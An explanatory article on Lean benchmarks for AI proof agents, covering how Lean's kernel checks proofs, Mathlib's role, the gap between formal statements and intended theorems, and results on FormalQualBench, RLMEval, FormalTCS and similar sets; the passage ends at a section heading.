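# Lean benchmarks for AI agents that prove graduate-level theorems, and whether the formal proofs prove the intended theorems

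## What Lean checks when it accepts a proof

Lean benchmarks for AI agents are collections of theorems stated in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, for which an AI system has to supply proofs. Lean users write definitions, theorem statements and proofs as code, and the software checks that each proof follows from the rules of the logic. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*. Benchmarks such as FormalQualBench, FormalProofBench, lean-eval and AutoformBench draw on graduate-level mathematics. How much their scores mean depends on what Lean has checked when it accepts a proof.

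Almost everyone who does mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, a large, human-reviewed library of definitions and proved theorems. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the library held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated. About 770 people had contributed, and there were 60 reviewers, including 28 maintainers who could accept contributions. When a benchmark item mentions a compact space or a Galois group, it normally uses Mathlib's definition, so whether the item states the intended theorem depends partly on how carefully the reviewers checked that definition.

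### A statement and its proof

Mathematicians use the word "theorem" both for a claim and for the claim together with its proof. Lean keeps the two apart. Here is a complete theorem on two lines, with its proof still missing:

```lean
theorem small_sum :
    1 + 1 = 2 := by sorry
```

The formal statement is between the first colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. If a theorem has hypotheses, they are listed before the colon. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, states the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means by listing two real numbers a and b, then the named assumptions 0 ≤ a and 0 ≤ b, and then, after a colon, the conclusion √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2.

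The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof or definition. Lean compiles the file and issues a warning. At this point it has confirmed only that the statement is well formed, which is to say that every symbol has a definition and that the two sides of the equation are things of the same kind. The statement 1 + 1 = 3 would get the same reception. A benchmark item usually looks just like this, a statement ending in `sorry`, and the task is to replace the last word:

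```lean
theorem small_sum :
    1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The instruction `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation by computing both sides, and using it here removes the warning. Lean has confirmed that the equation follows from the definitions of 1, 2 and addition, but it cannot check whether this is the equation the author intended. Lean treats numerals with no stated type as natural numbers, so an author who meant real numbers has proved a different theorem.

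A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended theorem can even make the formal statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

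### From code to proof term

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the stages in which Lean processes a file. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Macro expansion replaces convenient notation with more basic notation. Elaboration then translates this into Lean's core language, which is much smaller and leaves nothing implicit. The elaborator works out the types the author left out, determines which addition operation a plus sign refers to, and runs the instructions in the proof. The result is a proof term, a single expression in the core language that contains the whole proof.

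The kernel, the small core of Lean, checks each finished proof against the rules of the logic. Every expression in the core language has a type. For example, 1 has the type ℕ of natural numbers. Propositions are types as well, and a proof of a proposition is an expression whose type is that proposition. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of "every n has property P" is a function that turns each n into a proof of P for that n. To check a proof, the kernel works out its type and compares it with the statement.

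The proof term for `small_sum` is `Eq.refl (1 + 1)`, which applies the rule that everything equals itself. Its type is 1 + 1 = 1 + 1. The kernel unfolds the definition of addition and computes that 1 + 1 and 2 are the same number, so it accepts the term as a proof of 1 + 1 = 2. It would reject the same term as a proof of 1 + 1 = 3, because 1 + 1 and 3 compute to different numbers.

Most people write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that build the proof term piece by piece, instead of writing the term by hand. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a 1988 competition, a problem to prove that every composite number has the form xy + xz + yz + 1 with x, y and z positive integers. In the formal statement, the composite number is a·b, where a and b are each at least 2, and the goal is to find x, y and z. The language model GPT-4o proved it by choosing a − 1,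 b − 1 and 1. The rest of the proof is routine algebra, handled by `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, and `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities.

Tactics like these are large programs and may well contain bugs. The Lean Language Reference explains that this is tolerable because every tactic has to produce a term, which the kernel then checks. A faulty tactic can therefore fail to find a proof, but it cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. A reader has to trust only the small program that checks the proof, however complicated the search for it was. This also holds when an AI model did the searching, which is why Lean is attractive for checking machine-written mathematics.

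### Axioms and sorry

An axiom in Lean is a constant that a user postulates without proof. It can assert any proposition, and Lean does not check whether that proposition is true. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* shows the danger with an example in which one line postulates a false proposition and the next derives 2 = 5 from it. The kernel accepts both lines because the derivation is correct given the postulate.

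Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. The axiom `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient, the construction used to treat 1/2 and 2/4, for example, as one number. `Classical.choice` gives an element of any nonempty type. Benchmarks normally allow only these three axioms.

The placeholder `sorry` also works through an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. If a theorem's own proof is complete but relies on a lemma proved with `sorry`, the editor still shows the double tick that marks the theorem as proved, so the `sorry` is easy to miss. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. The list contains `sorryAx` for the first version of `small_sum`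 and is empty for the second.

A theorem whose proof uses only the standard axioms can still be conditional, because its statement can include assumptions as hypotheses. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, notes that a proof assistant establishes a formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions in use. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from research mathematics. Its main theorem on the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a problem about sets that contain a unit segment in every direction, depended only on the three standard axioms, but it also took a substantial estimate from the literature as an explicit hypothesis. The axiom list was accurate, but a reader still had to look at the statement to see that the result was conditional. A separate team later removed the condition by formalising the estimate.

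### What a proof agent does

A proof agent is an AI model that works in a loop with Lean and other tools, writing, compiling and repairing proofs without human help. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, attempts, time and a budget. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that runs as a public service. A user submits a Lean file with `sorry` where the proof should go. On each turn, the harness sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far. The model replies with reasoning and a request, such as to search Mathlib, edit the file or try a proof step. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and starts the next turn.

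Lean returns error messages and open goals, which are the claims still to be proved at a given point in the file. When the model submits, a separate program confirms that the statement is unchanged and runs the kernel on the finished proof. If the submission fails, a new conversation starts from the saved file and the model's notes. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop built at Meta, in which another model call summarizes the lessons of each failed round for the next one. The longest successful runs took up to 1,123 rounds, or 95 hours of work.

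Agents differ in how they divide their effort between reasoning and testing proofs in Lean. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports an average of 2,538 calls to Lean for each solved problem of PutnamBench, a set of competition problems. On the same set, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports a median of seven compilations before an accepted submission. The two figures probably do not count the same operation, but the gap is still large. In the mathematics runs that Ganguly and colleagues recorded, the model planned early and then tested steps in Lean. Turns with very long reasoning made up 24% of the first tenth of a run and under 2% of the last.

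All of this takes the formal statement as given. Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of informal definitions, statements or proofs into Lean, is a separate task from proving, although the same models often do both.

### From theorem to score

A benchmark result has five parts, and each can go wrong in a different way: the informal theorem, the formal statement, the submitted proof, the checker's verdict and the reported score.

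The informal theorem is the theorem stated in ordinary mathematical language. Textbooks leave conventions unstated, and sometimes the source does not contain a theorem. Roughly 60% of the problems in the Putnam Competition, the undergraduate contest behind PutnamBench, ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these problems, Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues had to separate the answer from the rest of the problem before they could write a statement, and they note that supplying the answer can remove the hardest part.

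Next, somebody writes the formal statement, the Lean code meant to express the informal theorem, without its proof. The statement has specification fidelity if, given all the definitions it relies on, it means the same as the informal theorem. Dropping a hypothesis can make it false, trivially true or merely different, and compiling the code will not reveal this. Numina Fuse, the software that Asher and colleagues built for supervising agents, tracks three kinds of evidence about each definition or theorem. The recorded status is what a person or an agent has marked in the project's plan. The checked status is whether the code compiles in Lean without errors or `sorry`. The third entry is whether the statement is faithful to its source, which only reviewing agents and people judge.

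The submitted proof may contain a hidden `sorry` or an extra axiom. It may also prove a different statement from the one the benchmark set, for instance because the file redefines a name that the statement uses. Benchmarks guard against this by comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the statement, often using Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers.

A bug in Lean's kernel could let a false theorem through, and so could a flaw in the software that isolates the submitted code and passes the proof to the kernel. Even if all this software works correctly, Lean can still accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem.

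The reported score is the total of the verdicts on a set of problems attempted under some budget. Lwin points out that a recorded failure may only mean that a service was unavailable, and that a recorded success may depend on reference solutions that the benchmark's rules exclude. Two systems can also get the same score on different tasks, if one received extra material or worked from corrected statements.

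Scores on the older benchmarks largely no longer distinguish between systems, which is the main reason evaluation has moved from competition problems to graduate mathematics. On miniF2F, a set of formalised olympiad problems, the best system solved 29.2% of the test problems in 2021, according to *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026). By July 2025 *Seed-Prover* (2025) had reached 99.6%, or 243 of 244 by the count in *From Solvers to Research* (2026). When Tsoukalas (2024) announced PutnamBench, only one of its 640 Lean problems had been solved by any method. Seed-Prover solved 331 of 657 a year later, and on 25 August 2026 Logical Intelligence published proofs for all 672 problems then in the set, after correcting 28 faulty statements. Manrique and colleagues counted four systems with full marks in October. Ganguly and colleagues found five on the leaderboard on 13 November, one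 of them with two repaired statements, at reported costs between $0.17 and $74 a problem. Moalla and colleagues therefore treat PutnamBench mainly as a test of efficiency. Systems still have room to improve on graduate material. Moalla and colleagues' own agent proved 14 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, which are at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, and Ganguly and colleagues' agent, which scored 99.7% on PutnamBench, scored 78.7% on a set about stochastic processes. For the *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, lean-eval's organisers also ask for hard theorems, usually with a known informal proof, that can be stated with no more than about a page of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

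## How FormalQualBench is built on Mathlib

FormalQualBench is a set of 23 Lean theorems at roughly the level of the qualifying exams that mathematics doctoral students take before starting research. It was published in 2026 by Math Inc, a company that builds AI systems for formalising mathematics. One of those systems, Gauss, turned a paper on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, according to Scientific American. The benchmark is much smaller in scale, and its repository's README presents it as a way for developers of proof agents to quickly test design decisions and measure their effect.

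Each theorem has its own small Lean module. The module contains any definitions the statement needs beyond Mathlib's, followed by one main theorem whose proof is `sorry`, so the agent does not have to formalize the statement. To check a proof, the user copies the original module into a challenge file, puts the proof in a solution file and runs Comparator, which is configured here to permit only Lean's three standard axioms. The README does not describe how Math Inc reviewed the statements.

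### The theorems and the results so far

Li, Zhu and Ren (2026), in *MerLean-Prover*, list all 23 theorems and mark the ten that their own agent, also called MerLean-Prover, managed to prove. Sorted by field, they are:

| Field | Proved by MerLean-Prover | Not proved by MerLean-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Functional analysis | Banach–Stone; Gleason–Kahane–Żelazko; von Neumann's double commutant theorem | Schauder's fixed-point theorem |
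| Complex and harmonic analysis | Runge's theorem | Pontryagin duality; Kakeya in three dimensions |
| Permutation groups | Burnside's theorem on prime degree; Jordan's theorem on derangements | Jordan's theorem on cycles |
| Combinatorics and convex geometry | De Bruijn–Erdős; colourful Carathéodory | Erdős discrepancy problem |
| Logic | Quantifier elimination for dense linear orders; Paris–Harrington principle | |
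| Topology | | Borsuk–Ulam |
| Algebra | | Hilbert's 17th problem; Quillen–Suslin |
| Number theory | | Green–Tao; bounded gaps between primes; Skolem–Mahler–Lech; ternary Goldbach; almost bounded values of the Collatz map |

The theorems' statements fit the exam level better than their proofs do. Ternary Goldbach, the theorem that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes, takes one line to state, but Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof is well over a hundred pages long and relies partly on computer calculation. Five other theorems on the list are research results from 2004 or later: Green–Tao, bounded gaps, Erdős discrepancy, Kakeya and the Collatz result. An agent that proved every theorem except these six would score 17.

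The official limit is four hours of running time per theorem. The rules that Li and colleagues followed don't limit spending, so cost is worth reporting alongside the score. On Math Inc's leaderboard, which Li and colleagues reproduced in May 2026, OpenGauss ranked first with 8 theorems. OpenGauss is Math Inc's own open-source harness, which runs Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, through a cycle of planning, proving, reviewing and replanning. Aristotle, a specialised prover, had 6, a score that Li and colleagues mark as unvalidated. The other entries were general coding agents. Claude Code proved 4 theorems on its own, 5 with added instruction files known as skills, and 3 with extra tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and software. OpenAI's Codex proved 5 on its own and 3 with both skills and extra tools. opencode, running Anthropic's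 Opus model, proved 5.

The numbers are too small to conclude that the extra tools did harm. When Moalla and colleagues reran Claude Code with the same model and time limit, it proved 7 theorems instead of 4. Their rerun used a setting in which a small model judges whether the work is complete, which may account for some of the difference. The results below are the ones for which they give costs; h1 is their own agent.

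| Agent and model | Time limit | Proved, of 23 | Cost per proved theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 (Math Inc's run) | 4 hours | 4 | $23.16 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 (rerun) | 4 hours | 7 | $17.28 |
| OpenGauss, Opus 4.6 | 4 hours | 8 | $24.93 |
| h1, Opus 4.6 (best of four runs) | 4 hours | 8 | $23.40 |
| h1, Opus 4.7 | 4 hours | 8 | $18.14 |
| MerLean-Prover, Opus 4.7 | 4 hours | 9 | $101.09 |
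| h1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 hours | 11 | $8.97 |
| h1, Opus 4.7 | none | 9 | $43.92 |
| MerLean-Prover, Opus 4.7 | none | 10 | $118.35 |
| h1, Opus 4.8 | none | 13 | $49.46 |
| h1, GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 14 | $26.38 |

The newer models account for most of the rise. With Opus 4.7, h1 proved one theorem fewer than MerLean-Prover, with or without the time limit, but with Opus 4.8 it proved three more than MerLean-Prover. Extra time also helped, but it raised the cost. Multiplying out the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol gives about $100 for the eleven theorems proved within four hours and about $370 for the fourteen proved without a limit.

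The four-hour limit also makes scores depend partly on luck. Li and colleagues ran their agent eight times on the Banach–Stone theorem, which recovers a compact space from the continuous functions on it. All eight runs produced a proof, but they took between 3.27 and 4.40 hours, so the same agent can pass on one run and fail on another.

In its README, Math Inc forecast that the benchmark would approach saturation within a few months, but the published results don't show this. The best score rose from 10 in May to 14 (61%) at the end of October, and Moalla and colleagues still describe the benchmark as unsaturated. Models released since then may do better. But some theorems on the list were bound to take longer to solve than a typical qualifying-exam problem, because their proofs are research papers.

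### One item: colouring an infinite graph

At the other extreme, MerLean-Prover proved the De Bruijn–Erdős theorem in 11 minutes, and OpenGauss did so in 12. The theorem is a useful example because it is short and Mathlib makes it easy to prove.

A graph is a set of vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. A colouring gives every vertex a colour so that the two ends of each edge have different colours. Nicolaas de Bruijn and Paul Erdős proved in 1951 that k colours are enough for a graph whenever they are enough for each of its finite subgraphs. This is immediate for a finite graph, which is one of its own finite subgraphs. If the graph is infinite, the colourings of different finite subgraphs may disagree where the subgraphs overlap, so the proof must show that a single colouring with k colours works for the whole graph.

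The following is a plausible formal statement, though not necessarily the one in the benchmark:

```lean
theorem de_bruijn_erdos {V : Type*}
    (G : SimpleGraph V) (k : ℕ)
    (h : ∀ s : Set V, s.Finite →
      (G.induce s).Colorable k) :
    G.Colorable k := by sorry
```

The first line introduces V, the type of vertices. `Type*` allows any type, finite or infinite, and the curly brackets mean that Lean works out V from the context when someone uses the theorem. The next variables are a graph G with these vertices and a natural number k. The hypothesis `h` begins with ∀, which means "for every", and `s : Set V` is a set of vertices. The arrow means "implies". `G.induce s` is the graph made up of the vertices in s and all the edges of G between them. So `h` is the assumption that k colours are enough for the part of G on every finite set of vertices. The conclusion, after the colon that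 follows this hypothesis, is that k colours are enough for G.

Most of the statement's content is in Mathlib's definitions. A `SimpleGraph` is a relation between vertices, with proofs that the relation is symmetric and that no vertex is related to itself. `Colorable k` means that the graph has at least one colouring with colours from `Fin k`, the type whose elements are 0, 1, …, k − 1. Mathlib defines a colouring of a graph G as a homomorphism (a map that sends edges to edges) from G to the complete graph on the colours, in which an edge joins every two different colours. The two ends of an edge in G must therefore have different colours, which matches the usual definition, but anyone checking the statement has to unfold several definitions to see this.

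Whoever writes such an item has to make choices that the textbook version leaves open. `SimpleGraph` excludes repeated edges and loops (edges from a vertex to itself). That loses nothing here, because repeated edges do not affect colourings and a graph with a loop has no colourings. A textbook's "finite subgraph" may leave out some of the edges between its vertices, while `induce` keeps them all. The two versions of the theorem are equivalent, since a colouring that works with all the edges also works with fewer. The theorem also holds for k = 0, where only a graph with no vertices can be coloured.

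Other choices would change the theorem. If the author assumed that V is finite, perhaps because another lemma needed it, the statement would still compile, but the proof would be trivial because s could be the set of all vertices. If the author let the number of colours depend on s, the statement would be that G can be coloured with finitely many colours whenever each of its finite pieces can. This is false, because every finite graph has such a colouring, but a graph with infinitely many vertices, all joined to one another, does not.

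The author could also have written the conclusion as `G.chromaticNumber ≤ k`, where the chromatic number is the smallest number of colours that is enough to colour the graph. In early versions of Mathlib the chromatic number was a natural number, and a graph that needed infinitely many colours got the value 0 as an arbitrary default. With that definition, the conclusion would have been weaker than intended, because it would hold automatically for exactly the graphs that the theorem is supposed to exclude. Mathlib's developers later changed the definition to give such graphs the value infinity, so the same line of code now expresses the intended conclusion.

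The proof is short because Mathlib already contains a more general theorem, so an agent doesn't have to build the compactness argument from scratch. If every finite subgraph of G has a homomorphism to a fixed finite graph F, then G has one too. Since colourings are homomorphisms to a complete graph, the agent can take F to be the complete graph on k colours. It then has to convert between Mathlib's general subgraphs and the induced ones in the hypothesis. The shortness of the proof probably explains why even Haiku, the smallest model that Li and colleagues tried, proved the theorem in 29 minutes for $2.25. In all eight repeated runs with the larger Opus model, the proof plan had two statements, the theorem and one helper.

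### How the library sets the difficulty

The formal statement of Burnside's theorem on permutation groups of prime degree needs no new definitions, because Mathlib already has all the notions it uses. A permutation group on a set is transitive if, for any two points, some element of the group moves the first to the second. Burnside's theorem is that a transitive group on a prime number of points either can move any ordered pair of distinct points to any other such pair, or has a transitive normal subgroup in which only the identity fixes a point. Mathlib's transitivity condition is named `IsPretransitive` because it also allows the empty set, which many textbooks exclude. The difference doesn't affect this theorem, because a set with a prime number of points cannot be empty.

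The statement is about as easy to write as the one about colourings, but far harder to prove. MerLean-Prover's proof took 3 hours 12 minutes and cost $184.27, and OpenGauss did not find one. MerLean-Prover followed Peter Müller's "quick proof" of 2005, which fills three journal pages. The agent's first plan had six statements. It grew to 12, then 21, and finally 32, as the agent found that steps it had treated as single lemmas needed further lemmas. Several of the added statements have little to do with groups, such as facts about polynomial coefficients and about which binomial coefficients a prime divides.

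Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MathlibLemma*, call small facts of this kind folklore lemmas, which mathematicians use without comment and the library may lack. When one is missing, the prover has to reconstruct it, which turns a single step into a long derivation that takes up room in the model's context. They note that when Terence Tao formalised a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, he too found that the "technical obvious steps" took longer than the interesting ones. They had language models write 4,028 such lemmas. Seven models together proved 37% of them, and no single model proved more than about 19%. The lemmas are probably easier for a current agent than those percentages suggest. The models could not search the library and had at most two chances to repair a proof, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran only with its reasoning switched off or set to low. In a sample of the lemmas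 that no model proved, 22% were mathematically unsound.

A lemma in the library also helps only if the agent can find it. Moalla and colleagues tested this on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at the level of qualifying exams or beyond. With all its tools, h1 running Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 63. Without the tools for searching Mathlib, looking up definitions and trying out fragments of proofs, it proved 49. With any one of the search tools, or the tool for running fragments, it recovered most of the loss. Li and colleagues report a pilot run on Banach–Stone that took 17 hours and in which the plan grew to 58 statements. They suspect that the agent had settled on a line of proof for which Mathlib offered few lemmas. The eight later runs on the theorem averaged about 16 statements.

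Mathlib also limits which theorems can enter the benchmark. Every item has to fit in a small module, so it can only use notions that Mathlib already has or that take a few lines to define. According to slides published by Groupe Calcul (2026), a French network for scientific computing, Mathlib has about 2.1 million lines and its coverage is broad but uneven, with algebra strong and large gaps in differential geometry. FormalQualBench has no theorem from differential geometry, although the subject is a standard part of doctoral programmes. Poiroux, of Math Inc, told Scientific American that the building blocks for many areas are still missing in Lean. Lean-eval allows about a page of extra definitions, which restricts its choice of theorems in a similar way. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore evidence about the parts of graduate mathematics whose theorems can be stated easily with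 Mathlib, and it would be risky to generalise from it to the rest.

Mathlib may contain enough to state a theorem but not enough to prove it. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem says that every continuous map from an n-dimensional sphere to n-dimensional space sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. Stating this requires only spheres and continuous functions, but the standard proofs use homology or the degree of a map. If Mathlib lacks what the proof needs, the agent has to develop it or find a more elementary proof. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) made this kind of construction the main task, with problems that require agents to build missing definitions and lemmas. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build what was missing.

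A FormalQualBench score therefore depends on both the agent and Mathlib. If Mathlib's contributors added Müller's lemmas, Burnside's theorem would become easy to prove, and if they added Burnside's theorem itself, an agent could finish by citing it. The agent's score would rise even though the agent had not improved. A Mathlib update can also rename a definition, so that theorem statements using the old name no longer compile, or change the definition's meaning, as happened with the chromatic number.

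Benchmarks avoid this by pinning versions, which means fixing one release of Lean and Mathlib for everyone. FormalQualBench's README specifies Comparator v4.28.0, and Li and colleagues used v4.28.0 of Lean and Mathlib. Agents that use the pinned release all have the same statements and available lemmas. But if a theorem was added to Mathlib after that release, a model trained later may reproduce the proof from its training data, and this would count as a solution.

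## Proving a given statement, translating a statement, and building missing theory

FormalQualBench gives an agent a formal statement to prove. Among other benchmarks that people describe as tests of formalisation, some also supply an informal proof, some require the agent to write the formal statement, and some use results for which Mathlib lacks definitions or lemmas. Scores on these tasks are not directly comparable, partly because a machine can fully score only some of the tasks.

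| Task | The agent receives | The agent returns | What a machine can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a given statement | A formal statement with its definitions | A Lean proof | Everything: whether the proof proves that statement from the permitted axioms |
| Translating a proof | The same, plus an informal proof | A Lean proof | Whether the proof is correct, but not whether it follows the informal one |
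| Translating a statement | An informal theorem and its context | A formal statement, sometimes with new definitions | Whether it compiles and, in some cases, whether it is equivalent to a reference statement |
| Building theory | A result or text that goes beyond Mathlib | Definitions and lemmas, usually with a proof of the result | Whether the lemmas hold for the definitions as written, but not whether the definitions are the intended ones |

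The Banach–Mazur theorem illustrates the differences. A normed space is one whose vectors have lengths, and it is separable if some countable set of its vectors comes arbitrarily close to every vector. The theorem is that every separable normed space over the real numbers has a copy, with all lengths preserved, inside the space of continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1. *Live Lean Triathlon* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues) states this in three lines of Lean. An agent starts from those three lines when it proves a given statement, and it also gets an informal proof when the task is proof translation.

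In statement translation, the agent gets only the English sentence and has to work out what "copy" means. The right choice is a linear map that preserves lengths. If the agent used Lean's arrow for linear maps in general, the file would compile but the theorem would be trivial, because the map that sends every vector to zero satisfies it. The agent must build theory when the proof needs lemmas that Mathlib lacks, or when the statement mentions something that nobody has yet defined in Lean. Cao and colleagues' code for this theorem is 885 lines long.

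*FormalProofBench* (2026) gives agents each of its 200 problems as both an informal theorem in English and a formal statement. The agents return only a proof, so the task is still proving rather than translation. Lean cannot check that the two versions match, so at least one person other than the contributor reviewed each problem.

### How much an informal proof helps

*RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) compared proving with proof translation on 613 theorems from six Lean projects, including the ones on Fermat's Last Theorem and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Each project has a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language whose theorems link to their Lean versions. With up to 128 attempts per theorem, the best model tested, a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proved 8.8% of the theorems from the formal statement alone and 10.3% when it also had the informal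 proof.

Access to a project's auxiliary lemmas helped the model more than the informal proof did. About two thirds of the theorems in a typical project are auxiliary lemmas that do not appear in the blueprint. Poiroux and colleagues hid these lemmas in the normal mode and made them available in the easy mode. With the lemmas available, the model's score rose from 8.8% to 14.7% without the informal proof, and from 10.3% to 16.7% with it. The lemmas therefore added about six percentage points, and the informal proof added one and a half to two. Some of the informal proofs were too terse to be much use to a reader without the rest of the project.

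These percentages are now out of date. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new harness on 248 theorems from two of the six projects, in the easy mode and with informal proofs. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the new harness proved 82.66% of the theorems and Claude Code proved 86.69%. The two projects began in November 2023 and February 2024 and their proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

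Live Lean Triathlon adds a third kind of help, a sketch that lists intermediate lemmas already stated in Lean, each ending in `sorry`, so the agent doesn't have to choose or state them. The benchmark also has a bare mode, which gives the agent only the formal statement, and a blueprint mode, which adds an informal proof. It has 110 theorems, 93 of them from Wikipedia and a related list of notable theorems, and complete Lean proofs for 41. On a sample of 20 theorems, Claude Opus 4.7 proved 40% in the bare mode and 70% in each of the other two, and the sketch mode was faster and cheaper than the blueprint mode.

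A difference of six theorems is weak evidence. Cao and colleagues also report that DeepSeek v4 Pro, which was slower but less prone to stopping early, eventually proved more theorems in the bare mode than Claude did with sketches. Guidance may therefore matter most for an agent that stops early. The blueprints were also unusually helpful. While preparing the benchmark, the researchers ran an agent on the theorems, and when a gap in an informal proof made it fail, they rewrote the proof with more explicit steps.

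In AutoformBench, Cabannes and colleagues gave models passages from ordinary textbooks and lecture notes, and found almost no effect on the number of tasks solved. At reduced reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of the 341 tasks with the relevant passage and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without. Neither difference is statistically significant, although both models consulted the text in more than 93% of the runs where it was available. The text did matter for individual theorems. Opus proved Rouché's theorem, which compares the numbers of zeros of two complex functions, only when it could follow the book's plan. It proved a theorem about matrix approximation only without the book, because the book's argument led it into a dead end. The researchers attribute the small overall effect to current models already knowing the mathematics.

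A correct Lean proof need not follow the informal proof that the agent received. In a simple example from Chen and colleagues, the source sets a constant C to the larger of A and B, but the agent used C = A + B + 1 so that Lean's linear arithmetic could handle the inequalities directly. The difference doesn't matter for establishing that the theorem is true, but checking a particular published argument requires comparing the two proofs. *ProofFlow* (2025) provides 184 undergraduate theorems for such comparisons, each with an informal proof divided into steps and a hand-checked graph of which steps depend on which.

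### Knowing the mathematics and proving it in Lean

*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) separately measures what a model knows, what it can work out informally and what it can prove in Lean. The benchmark has 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields, 298 of them with Lean statements. One problem asks the model to prove a formula for the average time a random walk takes to reach one of two barriers. The direct-answer version asks the model to find the formula. The multiple-choice version asks which of five results would be most useful, and the answer is the optional stopping theorem.

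OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 82.88% on the multiple-choice questions and 64.2% on the direct-answer questions, but only 10.62% on the Lean proofs. Goedel-Prover-SFT, a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, got the same score on the proofs but only 4.9% on the direct-answer questions. It got 21.23% on the multiple-choice questions, about what guessing would give if every question has five options. Two models can therefore have the same proving score for different reasons. GPT-5.4 often knew the relevant theorem but could not write the proof, while Goedel-Prover-SFT had learnt patterns of Lean proof without being able to answer questions about the mathematics.

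The true gap for GPT-5.4 is probably smaller than the measured one. The three kinds of question do not cover the same set of problems, and finding a formula is easier than proving it. GPT-5.4 also wrote its proofs without an agent's tools. When Yuan and colleagues ran it in Codex, where it could search Mathlib and test its code, it proved 21 theorems it had missed. They also gave models the correct multiple-choice answer as a hint before the Lean proof. The hint helped two general-purpose DeepSeek models but lowered the scores of two versions of Goedel-Prover.

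### Writing the formal statement

*FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also called Formal TCS Bench, tests statement translation and proving on the same theorems. It takes one theorem from each of 143 papers at leading theoretical computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026. Five experts, with help from a coding agent, wrote a self-contained informal version of each theorem and a complete Lean proof, then removed the proof and kept the formal statement with its definitions. A model translates the informal version into Lean but proves the experts' formal statement, so a mistake in translation cannot lower its proving score.

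Claude Opus 5 did best on both tasks, with eight attempts at each item. It translated 16 of the 143 statements successfully (11.2%) and proved 41 (28.7%). Wang and colleagues conclude that writing the statement is the main bottleneck, but the two scores come from different tests. A translated statement counted only if an automatic test called BEq+ could prove it equivalent to the experts' version. Such a proof can be hard to find when two research-level statements use different definitions, even if both are right, so many of the translations counted as failures may be correct.

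Chen and colleagues replaced this test for that reason. They had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judge whether each Lean statement preserved the meaning of the original. By this measure, their harness translated 88 of the 143 theorems faithfully (61.5%) with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 82 (57.3%) with GLM-5.3. Claude Code translated 29.4% and 40.6% faithfully with the same two models. Because the new figures depend on a model's judgement, we can learn little about progress by comparing them with 11.2%. Compilation is a weak test of faithfulness, since 142 of the 143 statements compiled with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 54 of those.

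Statement translation is easier when the definitions already exist in Lean. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) pairs 619 informal statements from Lean projects with their formal versions and supplies the surrounding Lean context. A graduate textbook has no Lean context. A theorem in chapter 9 may use a term from chapter 7, which depends on two others from chapter 3. If Mathlib lacks any of these terms, the agent has to build the missing definitions before it can translate the theorem.

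*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and Babayan, 2026) collects about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks, and records about 178,000 dependencies between them. The best systems in the paper translated 9.8% of theorem statements and 16.7% of definitions correctly. On 700 items with the deepest chains of dependencies, the best score was 2.6%. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. The drop with depth is to be expected, since a mistake in an early definition can make everything that uses it wrong.

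### Textbook context and missing theory

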